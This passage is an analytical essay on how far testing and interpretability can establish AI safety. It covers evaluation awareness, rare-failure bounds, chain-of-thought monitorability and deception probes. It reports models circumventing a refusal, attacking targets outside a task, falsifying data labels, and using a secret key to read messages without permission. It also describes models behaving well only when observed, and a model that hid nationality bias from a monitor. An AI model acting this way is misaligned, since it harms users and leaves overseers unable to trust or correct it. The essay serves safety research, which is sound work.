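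Anthropic invited commentaries on the work from several experts, including the neuroscientists who developed the brain theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of questions while the report was still changing, partly in response to those questions. An independent explainer, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the result is no evidence for or against subjective experience.

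### What a realist can still believe

Passing these tests does not show that a theory has identified the one true algorithm in a network. A perfect score may reflect a mapping that is too flexible, and several explanations can pass even strict tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that this need not be a problem for realists in principle. A realist who wants to identify the true algorithm needs evidence that rules out the alternatives, and must show that it does.

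Until then, a more careful realist believes only what all the surviving explanations share. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should report the whole set of explanations that the evidence doesn't distinguish, which they call an equivalence class, instead of one member of it. For the network with two copies of its input, someone who has only removed nodes should report that either copy is enough, not that *A* is the circuit. For the XOR network with 12 valid mappings, a realist could believe that a particular neuron detects when both inputs are 1, since this is true in all 12 mappings, and stay neutral about which formula the network follows.

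The same caution applies to a direction for refusal. Joshi and colleagues distinguish between evidence from probes and evidence from interventions. A successful probe shows that refusal can be read off a layer, while a successful intervention shows that changing the activations there changes how often the model refuses under the conditions tested. Neither shows that the direction is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that it will still work against an unseen jailbreak.

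The realism that remains is therefore relative to three choices: which mappings to allow, which interventions to try, and which null models to compare with. It is still realism because, once researchers have made those choices, the network determines the result, such as whether a linear mapping succeeds on new inputs. It also goes beyond what an instrumentalist needs for prediction, because it includes claims about what would happen if someone changed the network's internals. Applied to Claude, it supports the belief that some of the representations behind what the model can say also take part in its silent reasoning, but not yet the belief that everything the model reasons with passes through them. Someone would have to know the latter before treating an innocent-looking list of words as a sign that the model has nothing harmful in mind.

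## Failures that testing cannot rule out

Even when nobody can establish what a network computes, a developer can test its behaviour repeatedly to see whether a theory about it ever fails. A theory that passes every test can still mislead overseers for three reasons: a rival theory may predict the same results, the failures may be too rare for the tests to catch, or the model may change after the tests.

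GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, had a perfect record on several tests. One of them, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), examined what a model does after a second model refuses it permission to run a command. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In another test, the models worked on extremely hard hacking exercises while an easier target outside the assigned task was within reach. Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI warns that such results don't establish that Astra will respect limits in other settings.

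### Rivals that agree on every test

These results fit both the theory that Astra behaves well and the theory that it behaves well only when it thinks somebody is watching. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, because the evidence doesn't determine which theory is true.

If a model recognises that it is being tested, the reassuring theory and its rival both predict with certainty that it will behave well. By Bayes' rule, good behaviour on any number of such tests therefore leaves the odds between the theories unchanged. Someone who thought the reassuring theory nine times as likely as its rival before the tests should still think so afterwards.

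Models probably don't recognise every test, so real tests provide some information. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests and, if the rival theory is true, misbehaves in a tenth of the others. Under that theory, each test has a probability of 1 − 0.1(1 − *r*) of being clean. The table shows how much 1,000 clean tests raise the odds that the model simply behaves well.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Unrecognised tests in 1,000 | Odds rise by a factor of |
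|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 10 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 100 | about 23,000 |

In the last row, all the evidence comes from the 100 unrecognised tests out of 1,000, but the evaluator doesn't know which tests those are. The result also depends on how often the rival theory predicts misbehaviour. If it predicts misbehaviour in only one unrecognised situation in a thousand, even the last row's tests would raise the odds by a factor of just 1.1.

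Apollo Research reasoned in the same way about its own tests of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Given this awareness and the short time available for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

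Bad results can be ambiguous too. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge, for example by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. It often considered whether the environment was simulated and sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the test exaggerates the danger. The Institute doesn't know whether this is the case. It notes that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of bounds, so a model that describes its environment as simulated may still be dangerous.

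More tests can help only if the rival theories predict different results. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to telling a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one. The two look, weigh and feel the same, so weighing them repeatedly won't distinguish them, but holding a magnet near them will. They apply this to the proxy tasks that Nanda's team recommends. In their view, success on a proxy supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations on which the model would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. This condition is fair, and it doesn't count against proxy tasks in general, since researchers can choose a proxy to test a particular rival explanation.

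Several kinds of evidence could help show whether a model behaves well only when it is observed. Researchers can suppress the model's recognition of tests, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or look for a pathway inside the network through which that recognition affects the model's decisions. They can monitor the model in ordinary use, although any harm is real by then and the model may notice the monitoring. They can also build tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use.

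OpenAI tried to build such tests for Astra from 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had Astra and Sol each write a new one, while another model imitated the software tools' responses. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read messages without asking permission.

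These failures make the exercise more informative than a perfect score would have been, because they show that Astra wasn't on its best behaviour in every simulated task. The simulation was also fairly realistic. A judge model shown the original continuation and Astra's new one picked Astra's as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Still, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, but this exclusion misses any task in which a model suspected a test without saying so.

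### Rare failures

Now suppose the model can't recognise tests and testers draw prompts at random from real use. Testing can still miss a serious problem if failures are rare, because *n* runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The table shows what this upper bound allows.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that this allows, at a million uses |
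|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A developer with 3,000 clean runs therefore can't rule out 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be well below the bound, or even zero, but the tests alone are no reason to prefer zero to, say, 0.02%. Small samples also make it easy to miss a failure. Apollo found 17 cases of Astra falsifying labels in 10,000 runs, which suggests a rate of 0.17%. At that rate, there would be an 84% chance of seeing no cases in 100 runs, the number Apollo used for Sol.

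The bound applies only to the situation that testers sampled. Apollo ran the labelling task another 20,000 times with prompts that explained the harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. The upper bound for those prompts is 0.015%, less than a tenth of the rate that Apollo measured without the explanation. An evaluator who had tried only the second set of prompts would have badly underestimated how often Astra falsifies data when the explanation is missing.

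Engineers met this problem long before language models, when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear reactors. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior opinion about a program should conclude after it has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

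*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half, so a program that has worked perfectly for 1,000 hours has an even chance of working perfectly for another 1,000. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that has completed 3,000 runs without a failure has an even chance of completing its next 3,000 without one. At a million uses a day, those take about four minutes. Its chance of lasting the whole day without a failure is about 0.3%.

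Most people would give a well-tested chatbot better odds than that, but they would be drawing on something besides the tests, such as their knowledge of how developers trained it. Littlewood and Strigini accept that prior beliefs can justify more confidence, but only if those beliefs have a scientific basis. In their example, an observer wants to be 50% confident that a system will run for a million hours but can test it for only a thousand. The observer must essentially have believed in the million hours before testing began. For a language model, the equivalent would be a belief about its internals or training that somebody had established independently of the test results.

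Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a direct test would take. An aircraft system might need a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Engineers would expect to wait about 114,000 years for the first failure with ten copies running at once, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Developers of AI models can test more easily, because they can run thousands of copies in parallel without physical aircraft. Butler and Finelli accept that very high reliability is measurable in a system that receives few inputs and that engineers can test quickly, but a popular chatbot receives a great many inputs. Somebody also has to decide whether each output is a failure, which is harder for a long agent task than for a number on an instrument panel.

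Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that where they can, merely following a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that it can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability. Both positions are compatible with the 3/*n* bound. A few thousand well-chosen tests are enough if a developer can tolerate one failure in a thousand uses, but testing is harder to rely on when a single failure would be a disaster.

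#### Why safety margins and extra layers help less than expected

In other kinds of engineering, people build in a margin to cover what they can't test directly. If a bridge carries forty tonnes, nobody needs to test it with every smaller load. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software offers no such assurance, because it fails under particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than under too much of some measurable stress. Language models seem at least as bad in this respect, since a small change of wording can change what they do. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Astra's attacks on outside targets fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. This was a large improvement, but nobody could have calculated the remaining 2 from a theory of how strongly worded an instruction has to be.

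Another approach is to add layers of protection. If a model fails once in a thousand uses and a monitor misses one failure in a thousand, multiplying the two rates gives one undetected failure in a million uses, but the true rate may be higher. In experiments that combined programs written by separate teams for the same task, the combination was more reliable than a single program but much less reliable than multiplication implied, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody.

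A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and that on these the model fails 10% of the time and the monitor misses 10% of whatever it should catch. On all other inputs, both work perfectly. Averaged over all inputs, each layer has an error rate of 0.1%, and multiplying gives one undetected failure in a million. The real figure is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in ten thousand, a hundred times worse. A developer who has measured each layer separately has no way of seeing this in the results. The layers are still worth having, but their joint failure rate needs its own test, and that test is again subject to the 3/*n* bound.

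Fixing each failure as it appears does not solve the problem either. Common faults show up first, so the ones that remain are rarer and take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command and control system in which the average time between failures rose by a factor of 3.6 while total testing time rose by a factor of nearly twelve. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing one of these faults hardly improves the program, but many of them together could make it unreliable.

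### When the model changes

A repair also produces a new system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix. Strictly, the *n* in 3/*n* should include only runs of the version that people will use. Developers often retrain and replace language models, so they rarely have a long record for the current one.

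A training method's success with earlier models gives only limited confidence that the next model will behave well. Littlewood and Strigini examined this kind of inference for software, treating each product of a method as an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success. With no other information, the chance that the next product succeeds after *n* successes in *n* trials is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five well-behaved models in a row, the sixth would still have a 1/7 chance, or about 14%, of not behaving well. They think even this is probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones in some important way and engineers have no convincing measure of similarity.

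#### Two assumptions about structure

Critics of mechanistic interpretability have made this worry more specific. They argue that safety work based on a network's mechanisms relies on two assumptions:

- *Fixity of structure*: as AI systems become more capable, their structural properties will stay stable enough for researchers' techniques for finding those properties to remain relevant.
- *Reliability of extrapolation*: people can use those properties to make reliable claims about safety.

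Fixity can fail without any change to a model's weights. Suppose researchers have a good probe for plans in a model's activations, and a developer then connects the model to a notebook where it can store text between tasks. Part of a plan may now be in the notebook, where the probe can't read it. A new architecture is a more drastic change. When transformers replaced recurrent networks, much of what researchers knew about interpreting the older networks lost its value. Researchers have since shown that a newer design called Mamba is mathematically equivalent to a hidden form of the attention step in transformers, but they still had to adapt the transformer tools before applying them to it.

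The critics also expect future AI systems to design architectures that people barely understand, or to modify themselves. These scenarios are speculative, but automated design has already produced surprising results. In 1996, Adrian Thompson used a genetic algorithm to configure an electronic chip to tell two tones apart. Some parts of the resulting circuit would have looked useless on a wiring diagram, since they weren't connected to the path from input to output. But they were essential, because the circuit relied on electromagnetic effects between neighbouring components.

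High-level theories seem to have the advantage of applying across architectures. A mechanistic account in terms of particular attention heads doesn't make sense for a network that has none. The claim that "the model refuses requests that would help someone to hurt people" means the same thing for any architecture, so people can test it on very different models and compare the results.

But only a high-level theory's wording is sure to carry over to a new architecture. The evidence for the theory came from the old architecture, and if the new one produces refusals by a different mechanism, that evidence may be as misleading as the score of the detector whose test cases nearly all came from one mechanism. High-level theories therefore also assume that results extrapolate reliably. If anything, they depend on this assumption more than theories of the mechanism do, because someone who knows a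 mechanism may at least be able to tell which changes would disturb it.

The theories also tend to differ in how visibly they fail. A researcher who looks for an old circuit in a new kind of network will find it gone, but someone who believes that the company's models are honest gets no such warning when the next model arrives. Mechanistic tools can fail silently too, since a probe will keep producing scores after retraining even if its direction no longer represents the same thing. For oversight, a theory that fails visibly is often safer than one that still appears to hold.

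A general theory can also leave out details that matter in particular cases. Computer scientists describe quicksort and mergesort as equally efficient because the typical time each takes to sort a list of *n* items grows in proportion to *n* log *n*. This is true on any ordinary computer, but quicksort often runs faster in practice because it makes better use of the small, fast memory close to the processor. The description applies across computers because it omits the hardware, which determines which program finishes first. A theory of honesty that fits every architecture may similarly omit whatever determines how a particular model behaves in an unusual case.

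#### Written reasoning as evidence

Oversight of the most advanced models depends a good deal on the high-level theory that a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its decisions. These models write out a chain of thought before they act, and developers use other models to read it for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well this reading can detect misbehaviour. Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

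On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra is less monitorable than Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI said the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It also said that it has seen no evidence of hidden reasoning inside unrelated text, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. OpenAI still takes the trend seriously and wants ways to check alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought.

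Astra's new architecture might explain its greater control over its reasoning. The model reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it outputs any text. In the system card, OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain this control, which increased during training. A commentary, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, doubts that the loss of monitorability is unrelated to the architecture. The experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried more that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

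If OpenAI is right, developers need more than a fixed model structure, because training alone can make a theory about a model's reasoning less reliable, even when the architecture plays no part. More generally, a measurement can stop tracking what it is meant to measure once training rewards good results on it. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's chain of thought, so the cause remains uncertain.

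The decrease also affects how much the other tests of Astra prove. In the simulation of employees' coding tasks, OpenAI judged misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning. Astra's serious flags could have halved because it misbehaved less, because its reasoning revealed less, or both. The number of flags doesn't show which explanation is right. Actions can sometimes be judged without the reasoning, and OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor could catch many highly destructive ones this way. Subtler misbehaviour is harder to identify from actions alone. If a model does poor work on a safety evaluation, its actions may look the same whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose.

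## Deception, where known cases are missing

Developers who suspect that a model did poor work on purpose would like a detector for deception. An instrumentalist would judge the detector by its track record, as Google judges its misuse probes. But to compile that record, somebody has to know in which conversations a model was trying to deceive.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack known cases of deception. They focus on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. A model that only repeats a common error isn't strategically deceptive. Developers can measure many other unwanted behaviors, such as flattery, and train them away, but a strategically deceptive model might try to evade measurement.

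Without confirmed cases of deception, investigators can't estimate how often a detector misses it. They can count false alarms on ordinary conversations, but a detector that never raised an alarm would get a perfect score on that test. A few confirmed cases wouldn't be enough for a reliable estimate either. A detector that caught all ten of ten known deceptions could still be missing one in four overall.

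### Stick insects, dogs and poker players

Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from the study of animals. A stick insect deceives passively, because its body looks like a twig whatever it does. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be showing conditioned deception. Its owner thinks it needs the toilet, but the dog may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player who bluffs deceives strategically, because she bets to change what her opponent believes.

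We can test whether the dog is more like the poker player by changing what its owner believes. If the owner is plainly sceptical and the dog whines as before, it is probably acting from habit. We can ask the same question about a model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice. The model probably has no plan for what Alice should believe and is just responding to her name.

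Researchers who mix habits and strategies in one test set may get a misleading score, because the two may have little in common inside the network. A detector that caught only habits could score higher on such a set than one that caught every strategy.

### Role-play and changed beliefs

Chatbots have usually been reluctant to deceive, so researchers often put them into stories that call for it. In one example from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents. The President asks whether they are secure after a breach that the agent has reason to hide. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. An actor who lies on stage isn't trying to fool the audience, and Gemini may not have been trying to fool anyone either. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would be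 most likely to write such prompts, it very often suggested an AI safety researcher or a machine learning engineer. It rarely gave those answers for prompts from real users. (The question may itself have made Gemini suspicious, so this doesn't show what it recognised while playing the part.)

Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, gave an even odder response. A user asked it a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help to build a biological weapon, and told it to reply with a single letter. Gemma often chose a wrong answer and then wrote that it had done so to frustrate the user's plan. A model trying to trick the user would probably not have said so, unless it was not capable enough to hide it.

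A prompt can also change what a model believes. Researchers often establish a model's belief in one conversation and count a contradictory statement in another as a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its own identity. If so, the claim was false but honest, and a benchmark that labelled it a lie would penalise a detector that correctly classified it as honest.

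These ambiguities are hard to resolve because we are unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires. On the intentional stance, we can usually infer an agent's beliefs from its desires and actions. We know roughly what a dog wants, for example, so we can infer some of its beliefs from its behaviour. In a plain conversation, a language model also does nothing except produce text, so nobody can catch it acting against its own words.

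### Ways round the shortage

Smith and colleagues consider five ways to work around the problem, and find each of them useful but incomplete.

Researchers could look for statements that a model makes but believes to be false, whatever its purpose. Such statements are easier to elicit than strategic deception. But researchers would still have to know what the model believes and decide whether a line spoken in a story counts. They would also miss a model that misleads people by choosing which facts to state.

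Researchers could instead label deception using the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, there is little doubt that it does, and Smith and colleagues thought this method was sound for 2025 models. But it labels deception as honest whenever the model leaves its intent out of its reasoning. A detector could then score perfectly by recognising text about deception, and the score wouldn't show whether the detector works on a model that plans without writing anything down. This problem has become more pressing now that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

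Some researchers train models to create known cases of deception, for instance on invented documents meant to give a model a particular belief. Checking that the training worked requires the same methods as finding out what an ordinary model believes. Slocum and colleagues found that such training sometimes fails to implant the belief, especially if the belief is implausible. Training a model to lie may also produce only a habit of saying false things. If researchers also train the model to hide its belief, they lose one of their main ways of checking that it has the belief.

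Realistic work is a more promising source of known cases of deception, because investigators can check what an agent says against the files it edits or the code it runs. The data labels that OpenAI's models falsified in Apollo Research's tests are closer to such a case than a story about the President is. But realistic cases have more possible explanations, so investigators would have to rule out confusion, habit, and a belief that the task was only a simulation.

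The last option is to train a detector on simple cases and hope that it generalises to strategic ones. Smith and colleagues object that nobody could show that it had generalised, and a developer would want some evidence of that before halting a release because of the detector's warning. They don't claim that the approach will fail.

### How well deception probes transfer

Researchers can't test probes on confirmed strategic deception, but they can test whether a probe trained on one kind of dishonesty works on another. Most of the recent experiments use prompts that tell a model to lie or assign it a role. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, and Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, used such prompts with Google's Gemma models. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*,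 started from role-play, while Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, started from true and false statements. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, built five settings in which deception is advantageous, including a card game and a used-car sale, without ever telling their models to deceive. They tried to predict the sentence at which a model's reasoning becomes committed to deception.

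The table gives AUC scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Study and model | Trained on | Tested on | AUC | What decided the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar, Gemma 3 27B | False answers on instruction | Role-play; MASK | 0.46; 0.15 | The prompt; a contradiction of the model's estimated belief |
| Natarajan and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | True and false factual statements after an instruction to be honest or deceptive | Ten sets of conversations | 0.69 on average | Each benchmark's own rules |
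| Ying and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | Five kinds of true and false statement | Lies that flatter the user's opinion | About 0.55 | Whether the model dropped its earlier answer to agree with the user |
| Yoo and Skapars, Llama 3.1 8B | Role-play | Insider trading (two sets); deliberate underperformance | 0.87 and 0.71; 0.61 | The judgement of another model, GPT-4o |
| Merrill and Srivastava, four reasoning models | Four of the five settings | The fifth | 0.71 to 0.76, using the best features for each model | The facts of the setting, such as which cards the model played |

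These are poor scores for a safety check. An AUC of 0.15 means the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. For the largest model, the individual scores in Kumar's paper average about 0.42, but a summary elsewhere in the paper gives the average as 0.60. Both figures are far below the near-perfect scores the same probes reached on data like their training data.

High scores can also be misleading. Between 29 and 41% of the answers that Kumar's main data set labels deceptive were in fact correct, because the model had failed to lie as instructed. In the two models where Kumar separated these answers from the real lies, the probe scored at least 0.998 on both groups. It had therefore learned to recognise the instruction to lie, or perhaps an intention that the instruction produced, and would have flagged the answers whether or not they were false. Similarly,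 the probe in *Rift* (2026) transferred perfectly between topics such as geography and science, but all the lies came from one prompt template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template rather than deception.

Networks can contain the relevant information even when probes score low. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on examples from the same data set they tested it on, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on every kind of dishonesty at once, and it did well on all of them. Some direction in the activations therefore separates true from false across all these cases, but Ying and colleagues found it by including labelled examples of the cases on which other probes fail. Steering along that direction made the model's answers slightly worse, so the model may not use it when producing answers.

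Yoo and Skapars ran into the same dependence on labels. They broke the activations down into 100 directions and searched for a small group on which a probe trained on role-play would transfer. The search raised the score for deliberate underperformance from 0.61 to 0.83, but it used labelled examples of deliberate underperformance to choose the directions. When a language model chose them from descriptions of what each seemed to represent, without those labels, the score was only 0.66. (The same method did much better on the harder insider-trading set, raising the score from 0.71 to 0.88.)

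Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should give up on a universal detector and match each probe to the kind of deception they fear. Picking the best of their specialised probes for each data set would have raised the average from 0.69 to 0.80, but they could identify those probes only from the results. They also tried choosing probes in advance, on invented conversations of 16 known types, and the probe designed for the type beat the standard probe in 12 of the 16. Matching probes to deception is sensible for familiar kinds of lie, but it helps less with a model that deceives its developers in a way nobody has yet seen, because they wouldn't know which probe to choose.

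Some fragility comes from narrow training data. Kumar found that asking the largest Gemma model to write in another style, such as a pirate's, reduced an ordinary probe's performance to chance, while a probe trained on several styles scored 0.98 on styles it had not seen. But Kumar measured the failure and the recovery at different layers. At the layer where the recovery was measured, even the ordinary probe averaged 0.92, so much of the apparent recovery may come from the change of layer.

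### Summaries that pass a monitor

Friedman and Duede think internal methods like these are "too fragile" to answer the questions that matter about language models. They would start from behaviour in a wide variety of conditions and largely set aside whether the model has mental states. Researchers could vary the instructions, the tools, the kind of request, or the length of the preceding conversation. As an example, they describe experiments by Geng and colleagues in which models that had debated or read about an issue changed both their stated opinions and their choices. A developer can act on that result without deciding whether the models' beliefs had changed.

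A realist can reply that we should expect this approach to fail for deception, because a sufficiently capable deceptive model behaves like an honest one whenever someone is checking.

An experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, which Smith and colleagues discuss, is a good test of both positions. A model summarised loan applications, and a second copy of it read each summary and made the decision. The researchers deliberately biased the data so that the model earned more reward when applicants of certain nationalities succeeded. A monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. After training, the model described applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, so the second copy could follow the bias without any explicit mention of nationality for the monitor to penalise.

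The model may have worked out how to get a hidden signal past the monitor, or training may have given it a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities, with no representation of the monitor. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but they say further investigation is needed to tell.

Friedman and Duede want severe tests, which a theory would almost certainly fail if it were false. For the loan model, researchers could try changes such as these:

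| Change | If it is a habit | If it is a strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Alter only the applicant's nationality | The tone changes | The tone changes |
| Tell the model that the monitor is switched off | The tone stays as it was | The model may mention nationality openly |
| Tell the model that the reader ignores tone | The tone stays as it was | The model may look for another signal |

Changing the nationality reveals the discrimination under either theory, which is reason enough for a bank not to use the model. Friedman and Duede are right that behaviour can settle a question like this without any claim about intentions. The other two changes follow the same approach as the dog's sceptical owner. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), an analysis of existing deception benchmarks, includes a similar method that compares a model's behaviour when it has more or less reason to deceive.

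If the model is a capable strategist and recognises the experiment, it could summarise every application fairly until the researchers have finished. A fair model would produce the same results, so the rival hypotheses predict the same outcome on every test, and the tests are no longer severe. The model might also suspect a trick when someone tells it that the monitor is off, and keep to its usual tone. Friedman and Duede recognise this problem and leave open how to design behavioural tests for a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being observed.

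The realist is therefore right that behavioural evidence is limited, but this doesn't make the internal methods any better. A probe trained on role-play might well miss strategic deception in a model that writes loan summaries, so a negative result would offer little reassurance. Behavioural tests are probably the best place to start for the model that Farquhar and colleagues trained. If a model can recognise those tests, neither they nor the internal methods have a good enough record yet to be relied on.

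### What a mechanism would add, and what it would leave open

A mechanistic account of the loan model would trace how an applicant's nationality affects the tone of the summary. If the model acts from habit, nationality should affect the wording without involving any representation of the monitor. If it is following a strategy, it should represent what the monitor flags or what the reader will conclude, and that representation should affect the wording. Researchers could alter the representation directly and see whether the summaries change. They could do this even if the model still represented the monitor as on after being told it was off.

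Such an account would also depend less on confirmed cases of deception, because researchers could check some of its parts separately. For example, they could look for the model's representation of what a reader believes by using harmless stories in which one character is mistaken and the right answer is known. They would then have to show that the model also uses this representation in the loan summaries, which it might not. They could investigate that without first knowing whether the model is deceptive.

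Merrill and Srivastava have taken a step in this direction. Using only the card game, they selected between 0.8 and 8.3% of each model's attention heads. They then replaced the activity of these heads with activity from honest continuations of the same reasoning. In the other four settings, this made the sentence that committed the model to deception 31 to 77% less likely. Replacing random heads usually had less than half the effect of the weakest of these results, though the effect was larger in one model. An intervention that works in settings nobody used to design it is better evidence of a shared cause than a probe's score.

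But it is less clear whether the heads contribute to deception or to something broader that these settings have in common, such as favouring the model's own reward over the other person's interests. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that their labels record actions, "not intent". In one setting, the model guides somebody through a maze and earns money for each instruction. Every move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the model has misread the map. More precise interventions on the same labelled cases wouldn't settle the question, because the labels don't separate the two possibilities.

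Deception may also have no single mechanism. Smith and colleagues compare it to a discovered attack in chess, in which a player moves one piece out of the way so that another can attack. A chess program may use this tactic often enough for its opponents to plan around it, even though it has no component for discovered attacks and finds each one afresh by searching through possible moves. A model could likewise deceive regularly without having a component for deception. A realist who searched for a deception circuit and found none might wrongly conclude that the model was honest.

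Researchers therefore need a definition of deception before they can tell whether a mechanism counts as deception. Suppose they find that a feature in the loan model responds to the monitor and makes the criticism subtler, but that nothing in the model represents what anybody believes. This probably isn't deception if deception requires an attempt to cause a false belief, but it is if any learned behaviour that reliably misleads an overseer is enough. The mechanism is the same under both definitions, so researchers can't choose between them by studying it further.

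The choice of definition should depend on what the overseer needs to know. A bank should use the broad definition, because an applicant loses the loan either way. A developer who wants to know whether the model will evade the next monitor has more reason to use the narrow one. A habit learned in training against one monitor may not work against another, but a model that reasons about its overseers' beliefs could adapt without further training.

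## How much mechanism a safety decision needs

Evidence good enough for one decision can be far too weak for another. Suppose a probe for hidden goals flags 90% of the bad cases and 1% of the harmless ones on labelled examples, but nobody knows how a network produces the activity that the probe detects. This example is optimistic, because trustworthy labels for deception are scarce. A company could use the probe to choose which transcripts its staff should read, or to help decide whether to release a new model.

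### One probe, two decisions

The company has a million transcripts, of which 100 are bad. The probe flags 90 of these and 1% of the other 999,900, which makes 10,089 in all. Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged transcripts is bad, but reviewers who picked transcripts at random would have to read 900,000 to find as many. At five minutes each, reading the flagged transcripts takes about 840 hours, or a week's work for 21 people. If the company has the staff, it should use the probe.

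The probe might not work on this company's model. If it flagged bad transcripts no more often than harmless ones, the reviewers would find about one bad transcript instead of 90. They would have wasted a week, which the company can bear. They could guard against this by adding some known bad transcripts beforehand and counting how many the probe flags. Treating the 990,000 unflagged transcripts as safe would be the serious mistake.

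OpenAI's activation classifiers only have to flag what should be investigated. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), they check every token a model produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

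The release decision is harder. Before running the probe, the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a hidden goal. Suppose researchers found the same error rates when they tried the probe on whole models, some with hidden goals and some without. The company runs it on the new model and it stays silent. The chance of a hidden goal is now

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.011

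or about 1.1%. But the researchers measured those error rates on other models. Suppose there is an even chance that the probe doesn't transfer to this one, in which case it fires only at its false-alarm rate, whether or not there is a hidden goal. A model with a hidden goal would then produce silence with probability

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.545

and the chance of a hidden goal, given silence, is

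(0.1 × 0.545) / (0.1 × 0.545 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.058

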